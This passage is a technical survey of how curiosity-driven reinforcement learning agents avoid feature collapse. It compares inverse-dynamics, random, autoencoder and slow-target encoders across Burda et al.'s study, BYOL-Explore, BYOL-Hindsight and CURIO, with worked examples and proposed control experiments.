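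Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AVL-JEPA* that all these constraints act on the overall distribution of the features and don't depend on which action led to which change. An encoder can therefore satisfy them by representing varied backgrounds while losing the difference between two actions. To address this, *AVL-JEPA* adds an action-prediction loss to LeWorldModel's Gaussian term. On TwoRoom, where the agent has to pass through an opening between two rooms, raising the weight of the action loss from 0.05 to 5 increased the success rate from 85.2% to 92.8%. Doubling the weight to 10 made no further difference.

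### Contrastive inverse dynamics against the Gaussian regularizer

Boylan and Hokamp tested whether the action alone could replace the Gaussian term. They kept LeWorldModel's encoder, forward model and planner, and changed only what protects the encoder from collapse. Their inverse model outputs an estimated action âᵢ for each transition i in the batch. The loss then compares it with the actions from all N transitions:

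−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(−‖ âᵢ − aᵢ ‖² / c) / Σⱼ exp(−‖ âᵢ − aⱼ ‖² / c) ]

where c is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar actions. The estimate has to be closer to the true action than to the others. With a constant encoder, all the estimates are the same, and the loss can't fall below log N, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 transitions. With ordinary regression, a collapsed encoder loses only the variance of the actions. Boylan and Hokamp add the contrastive loss to the forward loss with a weight of 0.3 on all tasks.

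The table gives the planners' average success rates over three training runs.

| Task | Gaussian regularizer | Contrastive inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Reacher | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| PushT | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| Cube (robot arm moves a cube) | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| Scene (drawer, window, buttons and cube) | 58.0% | 80.0% |

The success rate on TwoRoom was 28% with neither form of protection. The contrastive version didn't collapse in any of these runs, including the three on Reacher, where plain regression had failed twice. However, Boylan and Hokamp chose the weight of 0.3 by testing for stability on Reacher, so that task isn't an independent check.

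The largest gain is on Scene, but a random policy succeeded in 52% of 50 episodes there because many episodes start close to the goal. The planner with the Gaussian regularizer was therefore hardly better than the random policy, even though its encoder hadn't collapsed. Plain inverse regression reached 75.3%, so most of the gain comes from using the actions rather than from the contrastive form. Boylan and Hokamp suggest that forcing the features into a Gaussian shape may hurt performance in complex scenes, but they add that their model had a lower one-step prediction error, which could explain part of the difference.

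The contrastive form matters less for an agent with a few discrete actions. In VizDoom, a batch contains many copies of each of the four actions, and treating the copies as wrong answers would penalize correct estimates. The inverse model in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module already classifies among the possible actions, so the module has a similar barrier against collapse, equal to the entropy of the actions.

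### Use in curiosity rewards

Curiosity rewards have been based on inverse-dynamics features since the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and they have also been based on features trained by reconstruction. The robot system of Zarifis and colleagues rewards prediction error on an autoencoder's features, and Pathak and colleagues cite 2015 work by Stadie and colleagues that did the same. The closest case covered here to a curiosity reward on constrained features is the comparison by Keller and colleagues, who computed prediction-error rewards on world models that included a term against collapse. The experiments above with whitening, contrastive losses and LeWorldModel's regularizer all concern planning from recorded data rather than curiosity rewards.

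One of Boylan and Hokamp's tests is relevant to curiosity. They took recorded transitions from PushT and Cube and replaced each action with one from a different recording, so that it no longer matched the outcome. The average prediction error rose 10- to 274-fold, depending on the task and the encoder. The error increased for at least 99.95% of the transitions, whether the encoder was trained with the Gaussian regularizer or with contrastive inverse dynamics. The forward loss over these features therefore rises sharply when outcomes are unexpected, as a curiosity reward should.

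Those encoders had finished training, though, and a curious agent's encoder keeps learning while the policy changes the data. If the agent spends a long time in one room, a constraint computed on recent frames stretches small differences within that room until they have variance 1. When the agent finds a new room, the same constraint shrinks the old differences to keep the variance at 1, and the rewards for familiar transitions change even though the agent has learned nothing new about them. Computing the constraint on a mixture of old and new observations would reduce these shifts.

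## Comparing pixel, random, autoencoder and inverse-dynamics features

Pixels, random features, autoencoder features and inverse-dynamics features all offer some protection against collapse, but each has its own weakness, and only experiments can show which weakness matters most. The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, which uses all four in the same kind of curious agent, is still the broadest test.

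### The agents and the three criteria

The 54 environments are 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robotics tasks (walking on four legs and juggling), a version of Pong with curious agents on both sides, and two versions of a 3-D maze. In the main tests, the agents train on the curiosity reward alone, and Burda and colleagues record the game score only to evaluate them.

They also hide the end of each episode from the agent. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, an agent that earns +1 for every step it stays alive scores well, so an end-of-episode signal would reveal information about the game's goal. Without that signal, dying is just a transition back to the start. The agents still learn to avoid it because they have seen the start many times and predict it well.

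All the agents train their policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually on 128 copies of the game at once. The learned and random encoders output 512 features. Unless stated otherwise, each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

Burda and colleagues rate the feature types on the three criteria introduced earlier: compactness, sufficiency and stability.

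| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| VAE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |

A collapsed encoder's features would be as compact as possible and, once they stopped changing, perfectly stable. Only the second criterion rules out collapse, and two of the four feature types are rated "maybe" on it. The ratings come from reasoning about each method, not from measurements of the features.

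The number of criteria a feature type meets doesn't predict its results either. Pixels and VAE features each fully meet two, more than the other two types, but pixels did worst. That may be because compactness matters most, since pixels are the only type that clearly fails on it, or because the pixel agent needs a different forward model, one that outputs an image. The study can't separate these two explanations.

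### Scores without a game reward

Burda and colleagues compared all four feature types on only nine games, eight from Atari plus Super Mario Bros. The pixel agents did badly on all of them. The VAE agents did as well as the random-feature and inverse-dynamics agents on some games and worse on others. VAE training was also somewhat unstable, so they left VAE features out of the later experiments. Xie and colleagues argue in their survey that autoencoder features keep too much irrelevant detail, which makes them vulnerable to noise. The results on the nine games don't show whether noise caused the instability.

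Only inverse-dynamics and random features were tested on all 48 Atari games. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of games. The last column, calculated for this reference, gives the probability of at least that many wins if a fair coin decided each game.

| Comparison of game scores | Share of games | Number of games | Probability by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-dynamics agent beats a random agent | 75% | 36 | 0.04% |
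| Random-feature agent beats a random agent | 70% | about 34 | 0.3% |
| Inverse-dynamics agent beats random-feature agent | 55% | about 26 | 33% |

Both kinds of curiosity reward clearly lead to higher scores than random play. The third row is much weaker evidence, because flipping a coin for each game would favor inverse dynamics at least this much one time in three. With 48 games, one type of feature would need to win about 32 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. The result is compatible with inverse-dynamics features being better on anywhere from about 40% to 67% of similar games. The winner of each game is also uncertain, because there were only three runs per game.

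A caption in the paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for most of the training period, at 71% of games (about 34) for inverse-dynamics features and 67% (about 32) for random features. The gap is still only two games.

Game score is also an indirect measure of exploration. In Breakout the two rise together, because each hit earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which makes the game harder to predict. But in Pong, episodes kept getting longer after the score stopped rising, which Burda and colleagues take as a sign that the agent was maximizing bounces instead of points. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could score below random play. If an agent scores highest with one feature type, it may have explored more, or the things that surprised it may have been worth more points.

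The other environments are less useful for comparing features, but they show more of what an agent can learn from curiosity alone. The walking robot has no natural score for exploration, but it learned something like walking. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator broke down and began cycling through background colors.

In Super Mario Bros., Burda and colleagues trained a random-feature agent on 2,048 copies of the game, and it discovered 11 levels. It did much better than an agent trained on 128 copies after the same number of network updates, although it saw 16 times as many frames per update. A frozen random encoder can therefore provide a useful reward over a long run, at least in a game with simple graphics. The difference also shows how much a result can depend on training settings unrelated to the features.

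### Transfer to new Mario levels

Burda and colleagues also tested whether the agents could use what they had learned on new levels. They trained agents on Level 1-1 of Super Mario Bros., then on Level 1-2 or Level 1-3, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. For comparison, they trained other agents from scratch on the new level.

Level 1-2 has the same daytime colors as Level 1-1 but a different layout and different enemies. Prior training helped both the random-feature and inverse-dynamics agents there. Level 1-3 changes the colors from day to night. On that level, prior training still helped the inverse-dynamics agent, though less than on Level 1-2, and didn't help the random-feature agent.

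Brightness may explain the difference. The agents see greyscale images, so a change from day to night alters the brightness of most of the screen. Random features change with it, as they would with any large change in the pixels, and the forward model has to predict features unlike any it trained on. Background brightness is the same before and after every action, so it doesn't help an inverse model identify the action, and the model's encoder is less likely to represent it.

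However, the test doesn't show which part of the agent transferred. The policy has its own network and reads the frames directly, so it also had to handle the new colors. The two policies had also trained on different rewards. The result comes from a single pair of levels with a color change, and Level 1-3 is harder in other ways. Burda and colleagues say the claim needs testing on many more levels. Xie and colleagues repeat the claim without this caution, writing that learned features "generalize better".

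### A television in the maze

The 3-D maze has nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earns +1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward based on either inverse-dynamics or random features usually learned to reach it every time.

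Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switches it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both feature types, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

The television keeps the raw reward high in one place, whereas encoder collapse brings it close to zero everywhere. Suppose the features of the different channels have a total variance of 1. The forward model can't predict which channel comes next, so the prediction that minimizes its error is the average of all of them, and the agent earns an average reward of 1.00 each time it presses the switch. Practice reduced the doorway's reward in the earlier example from 1.00 to 0.01, but it doesn't reduce this one.

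Inverse-dynamics features filtered out the white noise in VizDoom, but they don't filter out the television, because a sudden change of picture shows that the agent has just pressed the switch. A random encoder can't filter out the television either.

An encoder trained on the forward loss would probably begin to discard information about the television, along with any unfamiliar rooms. Not training the encoder on that loss prevents collapse, but it therefore also removes one way of filtering out noise.

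The two failures can look alike from the task score alone, because both agents stop making progress towards the goal. The raw reward distinguishes them, since it should stay large for the agent at the television while the features' standard deviations remain well above zero.

### The missing control

No agent in the study trains its encoder on the forward loss. The pixel and random encoders don't learn at all, and stop-gradients keep the forward loss from changing the other two. The study therefore compares four ways of avoiding collapse without an unprotected agent as a baseline, so it can't show how often collapse would happen in these games, how quickly, or how much it would lower the scores.

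Burda and colleagues don't report the spread or rank of the features during training either. An inverse-dynamics encoder could lose some directions of variation in one game and keep them in another, and the published results would show only a difference in score, which has many other possible causes.

The missing test could reuse Burda and colleagues' agent. Removing the second task and both stop-gradients would let its encoder learn from the forward loss. Running this version on the same 48 games, while recording the raw reward and the checks described earlier, would measure the problem that the four feature types are supposed to solve.

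### Comparisons since 2024

A literature search covering 2024 to 2026 found no study that repeats the 2018 comparison of all four feature types in the same agent design across dozens of games. The newer comparisons change other parts of the agent along with the features, but they still test some of the 2018 study's conclusions.

Burda and colleagues suggested that random features suffice while the images are simple and that learned features matter more in complex environments. *Just Cluster It* (2024) tested random and pretrained features with an exploration reward based on clustering the features instead of measuring prediction error. In two versions of a VizDoom task, agents with random features converged after about 1.5 and 1.8 million steps. Agents with features from DINO, a network pretrained on a large image collection, took about 1.7 and 1.9 million. In Habitat, a simulator with more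 complex indoor scenes, the DINO features worked better. These results fit the suggestion, but DINO features come from outside data and stay fixed, so they avoid the instability of features that the agent learns as it explores.

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested eight intrinsic rewards, which an agent computes for itself, in Super Mario Bros. without game rewards and in a grid world where the agent must find a key to open a door. Each setting had ten random seeds, whereas the 2018 study usually used three. The tests compare complete methods and don't isolate the effect of the encoder.

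Yuan and colleagues' main finding is that implementation details matter a great deal. Random network distillation scored zero in Super Mario Bros. when they only rescaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, but it worked when they subtracted a running mean and divided by a running standard deviation. They explain that, without this normalization, a random network's output may contain very little information about the image. A frozen encoder can therefore be nearly useless from the first step, even though training can't make it collapse.

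The choice of initial weights also mattered. Orthogonal weights, which start each layer with weight vectors at right angles to each other, helped most of the methods. For random network distillation, they worked better in Super Mario Bros. but worse in the grid world. A designer whose random features do badly should therefore try another normalization or initialization before concluding that the encoder has to be trained.

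Yuan and colleagues also compared their code with earlier published results. In the grid world, the success rate rose from 0% in the earlier results to 60% with their code, for both the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation. These changes are far larger than the two-game gap between inverse-dynamics and random features on Atari, so a small difference between feature types may be due more to how the agent was built than to the features.

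In a test that has some bearing on feature stability, they updated the networks behind each reward as often as the policy, or only 50%, 10% or 1% as often. Less frequent updates should make learned features change more slowly, but no setting was consistently best. This doesn't show that stable features are unimportant, because updating less often also slows the forward model's learning, which the reward depends on.

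Keller and colleagues' comparison of intrinsic rewards comes closest to testing features alone. Plain prediction error on the world model's internal state brought a larger average gain than inverse-dynamics features did. C-TeC, another method that learns its own feature space, gained only 0.8%. Keller and colleagues conclude that extra feature learning doesn't guarantee a better world model.

That result contradicts the 2018 study less directly than it seems to, because the inverse-dynamics encoder here takes the world model's state as its input, not an image. The comparison therefore tests whether a second encoder improves features that are already good, while Burda and colleagues had to obtain features from images. The best choice also varied between tasks. With one type of world model, inverse-dynamics features saved the most practice steps when agents that had learned to explore a simulated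 walker's environment later had to learn to run.

The results also cast doubt on the low ranking of autoencoder features. One type of world model in the comparison learns by reconstructing observations, with a penalty that makes its state easier to predict. This state resembles VAE features with a memory, and Keller and colleagues found that it was good enough for curiosity without additional features. The model's advantage over the VAE agents of 2018 could come from a more stable training method, the memory or the use of imagined experience, but the experiments don't separate these explanations.

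Combining feature types may work better than choosing one. Random network distillation gained 20.1% on average, and Never Give Up gained 23.8%. Never Give Up multiplies the random network distillation reward by a second novelty score, which uses inverse-dynamics features to measure how much an observation differs from others in the same episode. It did especially well on Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts tools. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. Most of that difference comes from exploration before this practice, so it doesn't measure the effect of combining features.

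### A reward trained on the forward loss alone

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of encoder that the 2018 study left out, though in a language model instead of a game-playing agent. The model writes programs to solve an open problem, such as fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. An evaluator scores the programs, and the model trains on the scores.

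The curiosity reward is based on the language model's own internal states. An encoder turns the state before each token into features, and a forward model predicts the next state's features from the current ones and the chosen token. Both networks train only on the distance between the prediction and the target, and nothing constrains the spread of the features. Because the distance isn't squared, halving all the features halves the loss instead of quartering it. Shrinking the features still lowers the loss, though, and a constant encoder brings it to zero.

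Adding this reward improved the average result on five of the six mathematical problems and made no visible difference on the sixth, compared with an otherwise identical system trained on task scores alone. The largest gain was 18.3%, with the largest of three language models on a problem about constructing matrices. The two smaller models gained 4.1% and 3.4% on the same problem. These figures are averages over three runs.

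Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their loss allows constant features and that their experiments don't rule out collapse. The task results can't show whether the encoder collapsed, because the method subtracts the average prediction error and divides by the standard deviation, which can turn tiny leftover errors into rewards of the usual size, as in the corridor example. The encoder may also have had too little training to collapse, since the published settings allow only about 3,200 updates with a small step size.

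Additional tests vary the weight of the reward, the type of forward model and the states that the encoder receives. States from the language model being trained worked better on most problems than states from a frozen copy or from a different frozen model. This is some evidence against always preferring stable inputs, but the encoder itself kept learning in all three versions, so the comparison doesn't test frozen features.

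Two further tests would help explain the gains. Replacing the prediction errors with random numbers, as Pathak and colleagues did in VizDoom, would show whether the errors contain useful information. Recording the features' standard deviations on a fixed set of tokens would show whether the encoder was collapsing.

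## Predicting a slow copy of the encoder: BYOL-Explore

BYOL-Explore trains its encoder on the forward loss, as CURIO does, but takes the prediction target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Guo and colleagues developed the method at DeepMind for games and 3-D tasks with sparse rewards. It has no inverse model, no decoder and no penalty on feature spread. The forward loss alone trains both the encoder and the forward model, and the policy receives its curiosity reward for raising that loss.

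BYOL-Explore is named after Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL), an image-learning method in which a network predicts the features that an older copy of itself produces. BYOL gives the network and its copy two altered versions of the same image, whereas BYOL-Explore gives the copy observations from later in the episode.

### From an observation to a prediction

The agent makes its predictions in five steps:

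1. The encoder φ turns the observation xₜ into features, 512 of them for Atari games and 256 for the 3-D tasks.
2. A recurrent network, which carries a vector from one step to the next, combines these features with the previous action: bₜ = h(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, φ(xₜ)). The vector bₜ summarizes what the agent has seen and done so far.
3. Another recurrent network starts from bₜ and steps through the next K actions without receiving any new observations. K is 8 for Atari and 10 for the 3-D tasks.
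4. After each action, a small network called the predictor outputs a prediction of the features at that point.
5. The slow copy of the encoder, written φ̄, encodes the observation that actually occurred there. Its output is the target.

The two recurrent networks and the predictor make up the forward model. Training uses recorded experience, so the forward model can receive the actions that the agent later took. The summary of the past matters most in the 3-D tasks, where an agent that turns around no longer sees what was in front of it.

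### The slow target

After each training step, the agent moves every weight of the copy 1% of the way towards the encoder's current weight:

copy's weight ← 0.99 × copy's weight + 0.01 × encoder's weight

Suppose one weight is 1.00 in the encoder and 0.50 in the copy. After one update, the copy's weight is 0.495 + 0.010 = 0.505. If the encoder's weight stays at 1.00, the copy's weight reaches 0.75 after 69 updates and 0.82 after 100.

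With ŷ for the prediction and y = φ̄(xₜ₊ₖ) for the target, the loss for a prediction k steps ahead is

‖ ŷ / ‖ŷ‖ − y / ‖y‖ ‖²

Like the cosine loss described earlier, this loss compares only directions. For example, a prediction of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and a target of (0, 2) becomes (0, 1). The loss is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. It would be the same if the target were (0, 20).

Normalizing the vectors can hide differences that an ordinary squared distance measures. In the earlier doorway example, the forward model predicted (0.4, 0.5) and the new room had features (1.0, 1.3), which gave a reward of 1.00. The two vectors point in almost the same direction, so the normalized loss is only about 0.0004. With 512 features instead of two, a new room can change the direction in many more ways.

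The loss includes a stop-gradient on the target, although gradient descent doesn't change the copy's weights anyway. The forward loss therefore trains the encoder only through the prediction.

A constant encoder is still a minimum of the loss, as it is with a stop-gradient alone, because its slow copy would be practically constant after about 1,000 updates. The slow target only changes the path training takes through possible encoders.

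### From the loss to the reward

With K = 8, the agent usually predicts each observation eight times, from one to eight steps in advance. The curiosity reward for a transition is the sum of the losses of these predictions. Suppose K = 3 and the losses for the observation at step 10 are 0.05 from step 9, 0.15 from step 8 and 0.40 from step 7. The reward for the transition into step 10 is then 0.60. The reward is therefore higher for an observation that the agent could predict only shortly before it occurs than for one it could predict well in advance.

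The agent normalizes these sums as rewards, subtracts their running mean and sets any negative results to zero. If the normalized rewards are 0.4, 1.0 and 2.5 and the running mean is 1.3, the policy receives 0, 0 and 1.2. Guo and colleagues call this prioritization, because the policy concentrates on the largest errors first.

BYOL-Explore's normalization slightly limits how much leftover errors are amplified. It adds 10⁻⁸ to the variance before taking the square root, so the divisor can't fall below 0.0001. The collapsed agent in the earlier corridor example would receive rewards of about 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 3. However, the agent normalizes rewards again later, which could bring them back to their usual size.

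Finally, the agent adds the curiosity reward to the normalized task reward, with a weight of 0.1 on Atari and 0.01 on the 3-D tasks.

### How random targets could lead to useful features

The copy starts with random weights, so at first the encoder and forward model learn to predict random features of future observations. Guo and colleagues argue that this pushes the encoder to represent whatever helps to predict the future. The averaging then passes this information to the copy. The copy's features become better targets, and predicting them improves the encoder further.

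This is an intuition, not a proof. It explains how the features could improve, but the same averaging would also pass on any loss of information. If the encoder stopped representing the key, the key would gradually disappear from the targets over the next few hundred updates, and the forward model would no longer have to predict it. To explain why useful features survive, Guo and colleagues cite theoretical work on related image methods.

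### Scores on Atari and in 3-D tasks

Guo and colleagues tested the agent on the ten Atari games that earlier work had identified as hardest to explore, and on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3-D tasks. In each 3-D task, the agent must handle objects in the right order to reach a large apple, the only source of reward. In Baseball, for instance, it must pick up a bat, knock down a ball, place the ball on a sensor and enter a chamber. Object shapes, colors and positions change every episode. One agent learned all eight tasks at once.

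The table gives human-normalized scores, where 0 is random play and 100 is average human performance. Guo and colleagues took the highest score each agent reached during training, capped it at 100 for each game or task, and averaged the results. They ran each agent with three random seeds.

| Agent | Ten Atari games | Eight 3-D tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6 | 69.9 |
| Random network distillation | 78.3 | 14.4 |
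| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 57.4 | 12.4 |
| No curiosity reward | 63.4 | 7.1 |
| BYOL-Explore, no prioritization | 92.7 | 65.5 |
| BYOL-Explore, one-step predictions | 97.5 | 50.6 |
| BYOL-Explore, separate networks | 80.8 | Not run |
| BYOL-Explore, frozen random targets | 6.8 | 19.9 |

The 3-D result is the stronger of the two. The agent beat the human average on four tasks, including Baseball. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make much progress. The new agent still scored zero on Remember Sensor, which requires remembering an earlier cue. Random network distillation reached a high score on only one task. Tuning both older methods separately, or giving them the same prioritization, helped only slightly.

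BYOL-Explore's lead over random network distillation on Atari comes almost entirely from two games. Pitfall! accounts for nearly 10 of the 15 points and Solaris for about 5, by this reference's calculation from the published scores. The cap on scores hides larger differences in other games. Without it, the median score was 332 for BYOL-Explore and 116 for random network distillation.

These comparisons test whole methods, and BYOL-Explore differs from the older ones in its memory, its longer predictions and the networks it shares with the policy, as well as in its targets. Longer predictions alone account for 19 points on the 3-D tasks, but they didn't raise the average score on Atari, where a single screen usually shows everything the agent needs.

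The scores also aren't comparable with those in the original paper on random network distillation, because that paper used sticky actions, the random action repeats described earlier, and Guo and colleagues didn't. Their code is proprietary, which makes the results harder to check.

For their comparison, Guo and colleagues built a version of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in which only the inverse loss trains the encoder, and the forward loss trains only the forward model. Their results therefore don't show how well the module would do if both losses trained the encoder.

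### Why did frozen random targets fail?

To test whether the target needs to move, Guo and colleagues set the averaging rate to 1, so the copy kept its random initial weights. The average Atari score fell from 93.6 to 6.8. They conclude that learned targets are vital for good performance.

That explanation alone doesn't account for such a poor result. Random network distillation also uses frozen, random targets, yet it scored 78.3. With frozen targets, BYOL-Explore did worse than the agent without curiosity on all ten games, including several where ordinary game rewards are enough to learn from.

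| Game | Moving target | Frozen random target | Random network distillation | No curiosity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 124,524 | 412 | 74,717 | 18,253 |
| Q*bert | 358,270 | 566 | 34,341 | 91,921 |
| Hero | 153,124 | 1,963 | 36,453 | 37,236 |
| Freeway | 32.1 | 6.1 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13,518 | 9 | 4,554 | 160 |

If the curiosity reward had been useless but had little influence, the agent would have scored near 63.4. Something about the frozen targets must have stopped it from learning what it could have learned from the game rewards. There are at least four possible reasons.

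- **The curiosity reward may have drowned out the game reward.** Random features change with every large movement on the screen, and the forward model may never have learned to predict them well eight steps ahead. Normalization would then have kept the reward large, and the policy could have spent its time causing big visual changes instead of scoring points.
- **Predicting random features may have damaged the policy's own input.** The policy shares the encoder and the first recurrent network with the forward model, and on Atari the prediction loss has a weight of 5 in the combined training loss. Random network distillation needs no such prediction of the future from the policy's memory.
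- **The frozen features may have been almost constant from the start.** The Atari encoder stacks 15 convolutional layers, which may be deep enough for the ReLU effect described earlier to make all the targets point nearly the same way. The reward would then consist mostly of small leftover errors. The network's normalization layers and shortcut connections may prevent this, so it needs measuring.
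- **The other settings may not have suited frozen targets.** Guo and colleagues changed only the averaging rate and kept the rest of the design, which they had built around a moving target.

The results on the 3-D tasks fit the explanations based on the curiosity reward and the shared networks. On these tasks, the curiosity reward had a tenth of its Atari weight and the prediction loss had a fifth of its Atari weight. The agent with frozen targets scored 19.9, higher than all three agents without BYOL-Explore. But the agent without curiosity scored only 7.1, so there was much less progress for frozen targets to disrupt.

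On the 3-D tasks, the agent with frozen random targets got the maximum score on Navigate Cubes, as did BYOL-Explore and random network distillation. It scored 4.24 on Wall Sensor, where BYOL-Explore scored 10.00, and close to zero on most of the other tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest that predicting random features encourages the agent to move around, which is enough for Navigate Cubes, while the other tasks require it to handle objects. Their explanation agrees with the earlier example of the nine-pixel key.

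The Atari figure therefore shows that freezing the target broke this particular agent. It doesn't contradict the 2018 study, in which agents with random features did almost as well as those with inverse-dynamics features. Repeating the test with separate networks and a smaller curiosity weight would show how much of the damage comes from the random targets themselves.

### Does reward learning protect the encoder?

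BYOL-Explore has a single prediction loss, but in the main experiments the losses that train the policy and its estimates of future reward also change the shared encoder. A constant encoder would leave the policy unable to tell one screen from another, so these losses could be what prevents collapse.

This combination is common. Ivashkov and colleagues describe how the planning agent TD-MPC also predicts the output of a moving-average encoder but needs reward supervision too. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a curious agent that likewise trains one encoder with gradients from both the policy and the world model, so that the features stay useful for the agent's task.

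BYOL-Explore with separate networks is a more informative test, because only the forward loss trains the encoder that defines the curiosity reward. That agent scored 80.8 on Atari, 17 points more than the agent without curiosity, and 9,091 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent without curiosity scored 160. A fully collapsed encoder would be very unlikely to produce a reward that leads an agent through so many rooms, so reward learning doesn't seem necessary to prevent complete collapse.

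It could still prevent partial collapse, since sharing the networks raised the average by another 13 points, but about three quarters of that difference comes from Pitfall!, where the score was 25,176 with shared networks and 0 with separate ones. With separate networks, the policy also can't use features trained by prediction, so it may have learned more slowly even if the curiosity reward was just as good. Guo and colleagues didn't run this version on the 3-D tasks because it needs twice the memory.

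The runs without any game reward are also evidence that game rewards aren't essential. With only the curiosity reward, BYOL-Explore found more than 20 rooms on average in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 17 in the best published result for random network distillation. It also had the highest game score of the three curiosity methods on seven of the ten Atari games. But learning from the curiosity reward could still have shaped the shared encoder, so these runs are weaker evidence than the run with separate networks.

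### The averaging rate and the missing control

Guo and colleagues also varied the averaging rate on the 3-D tasks. They report that the agent was fairly robust to these changes and did best at 0.99. Together with the frozen-target test, this suggests that the target has to keep updating but that the exact rate matters less.

The paper reports no run without the stop-gradient. Deleting it from the formula would not be a useful test, because the loss doesn't train the copy's weights anyway. The right control would use the encoder's own current output as the target and let the gradient flow through both the target and the prediction. If that agent collapsed while the standard one kept its features, the comparison would show that the protection prevents collapse. Without this control, BYOL-Explore's success shows that the design can work, but not how much the protection matters.

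An intermediate version would also use the current encoder for the target, but with a stop-gradient. This would separate the effect of a slow target from the effect of blocking the gradient. Work on other kinds of agent suggests that the slowness is sometimes unnecessary:

- *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), which trains agents to imitate recorded behavior, reports that a moving-average target wasn't needed when the inputs weren't images. With images, a fast one made training more stable. That paper defines the rate the other way round, so its value of 0.99 means that the copy takes 99% of its new weight from the current encoder, compared with 1% in BYOL-Explore.
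- *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stop-gradient on the target and gives the encoder 0.3 times the learning rate of the forward model. This slows the encoder itself instead of keeping a slow copy.

Neither agent earns a reward for prediction errors, so the best rate could differ for a curious agent, which also needs a stable reward.

Guo and colleagues don't report the spread or effective rank of the features either, so partial collapse remains possible. Anyone who repeats the experiment should measure the features after rescaling them to length one, because the loss uses them in that form. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a paper on policies that adapt while in use, explains why the length of the features can be misleading. Its encoder ends in a layer that keeps their length nearly constant, so in a collapse they all point the same way instead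 of shrinking to zero. In the paper's experiment, removing a reconstruction loss made the average distance between the features of different outcomes 644 times smaller.

### When the environment is random

A slow target doesn't stop randomness from producing a permanent reward, but training the encoder by prediction might filter out some of the noise. Guo and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge by placing a panel of random grey blocks next to the game screen. The blocks changed whenever the agent chose to do nothing, so the panel worked like the television in the maze. The agent trained with random network distillation made no progress because it kept choosing that action to see new patterns. BYOL-Explore, with a larger predictor than usual, coped with the noise.

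Later experiments showed that this filtering isn't reliable. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) tested BYOL-Explore in a small maze, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and must get past four blocks. In one version, doing nothing added a layer of random pixels to the agent's view, and BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly. When the blocks moved at random instead, it rarely got past the second one. The maze noise may have been harder to filter out because it affected the same view as the useful information, whereas the Atari noise had its own half of the image.

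The protection against collapse may also contribute to the problem. In the one-dimensional example, all the pressure to shrink an unpredictable feature reached the encoder through the target. BYOL-Explore blocks that route, so its encoder can drop noise only indirectly, by leaving it out of what it passes to the predictor, after which the slow copy gradually drops it too. This explanation is inferred from the method, and the experiments did not test it.

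Jarrett and colleagues address randomness with a version called BYOL-Hindsight. It adds a network, the generator, that receives the actual outcome and produces a vector z, which the forward model gets as an extra input. In the television example, z can record the random draw that selected the channel. Once the forward model has learned what each channel looks like, it can predict the picture from z, and pressing the switch no longer earns a reward.

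This creates a new way for the reward to vanish. If z contained the whole outcome, the forward model could simply copy it, and the error would be zero even in rooms the agent had never seen. Jarrett and colleagues therefore add a term that penalizes z for depending on the agent's situation or action. The reward for one transition is

(1/λ) ‖ y − f(bₜ, aₜ, z) ‖² + log [ p(z | bₜ, aₜ) / p(z) ]

where y is the target, rescaled to length one, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The logarithm is zero when the situation and action contain no information about z. The generator is thus free to describe pure chance but pays for describing anything the forward model could have predicted.

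Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, the average reward is at least as large as the divergence between the environment's true behavior and the learned model. They also prove that the reward can reach zero everywhere if the networks can represent the environment exactly. In practice, the agent only approximates this, because another network has to estimate the second term by comparing the true z with others from the batch, and its estimate tends to be too low.

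In the maze, BYOL-Hindsight got past all four blocks with every type of noise. On Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made no progress on curiosity alone and little progress when it also received game rewards, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms in both cases. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. These experiments used three seeds. BYOL-Hindsight also did better on most of the ten hard Atari games with sticky actions, though this comparison used only one seed per game.

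BYOL-Hindsight keeps BYOL-Explore's moving-average target, so its success suggests that the original agent failed because it was rewarded for noise, not because its encoder had collapsed. However, the extra input also changes the loss that trains the encoder. Logging the raw reward would show which explanation is right, as in the television example.

### Later exploration methods

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found only one new method that rewards the agent for errors in predicting a moving-average encoder's output, Li and colleagues' GLANCE, described earlier.

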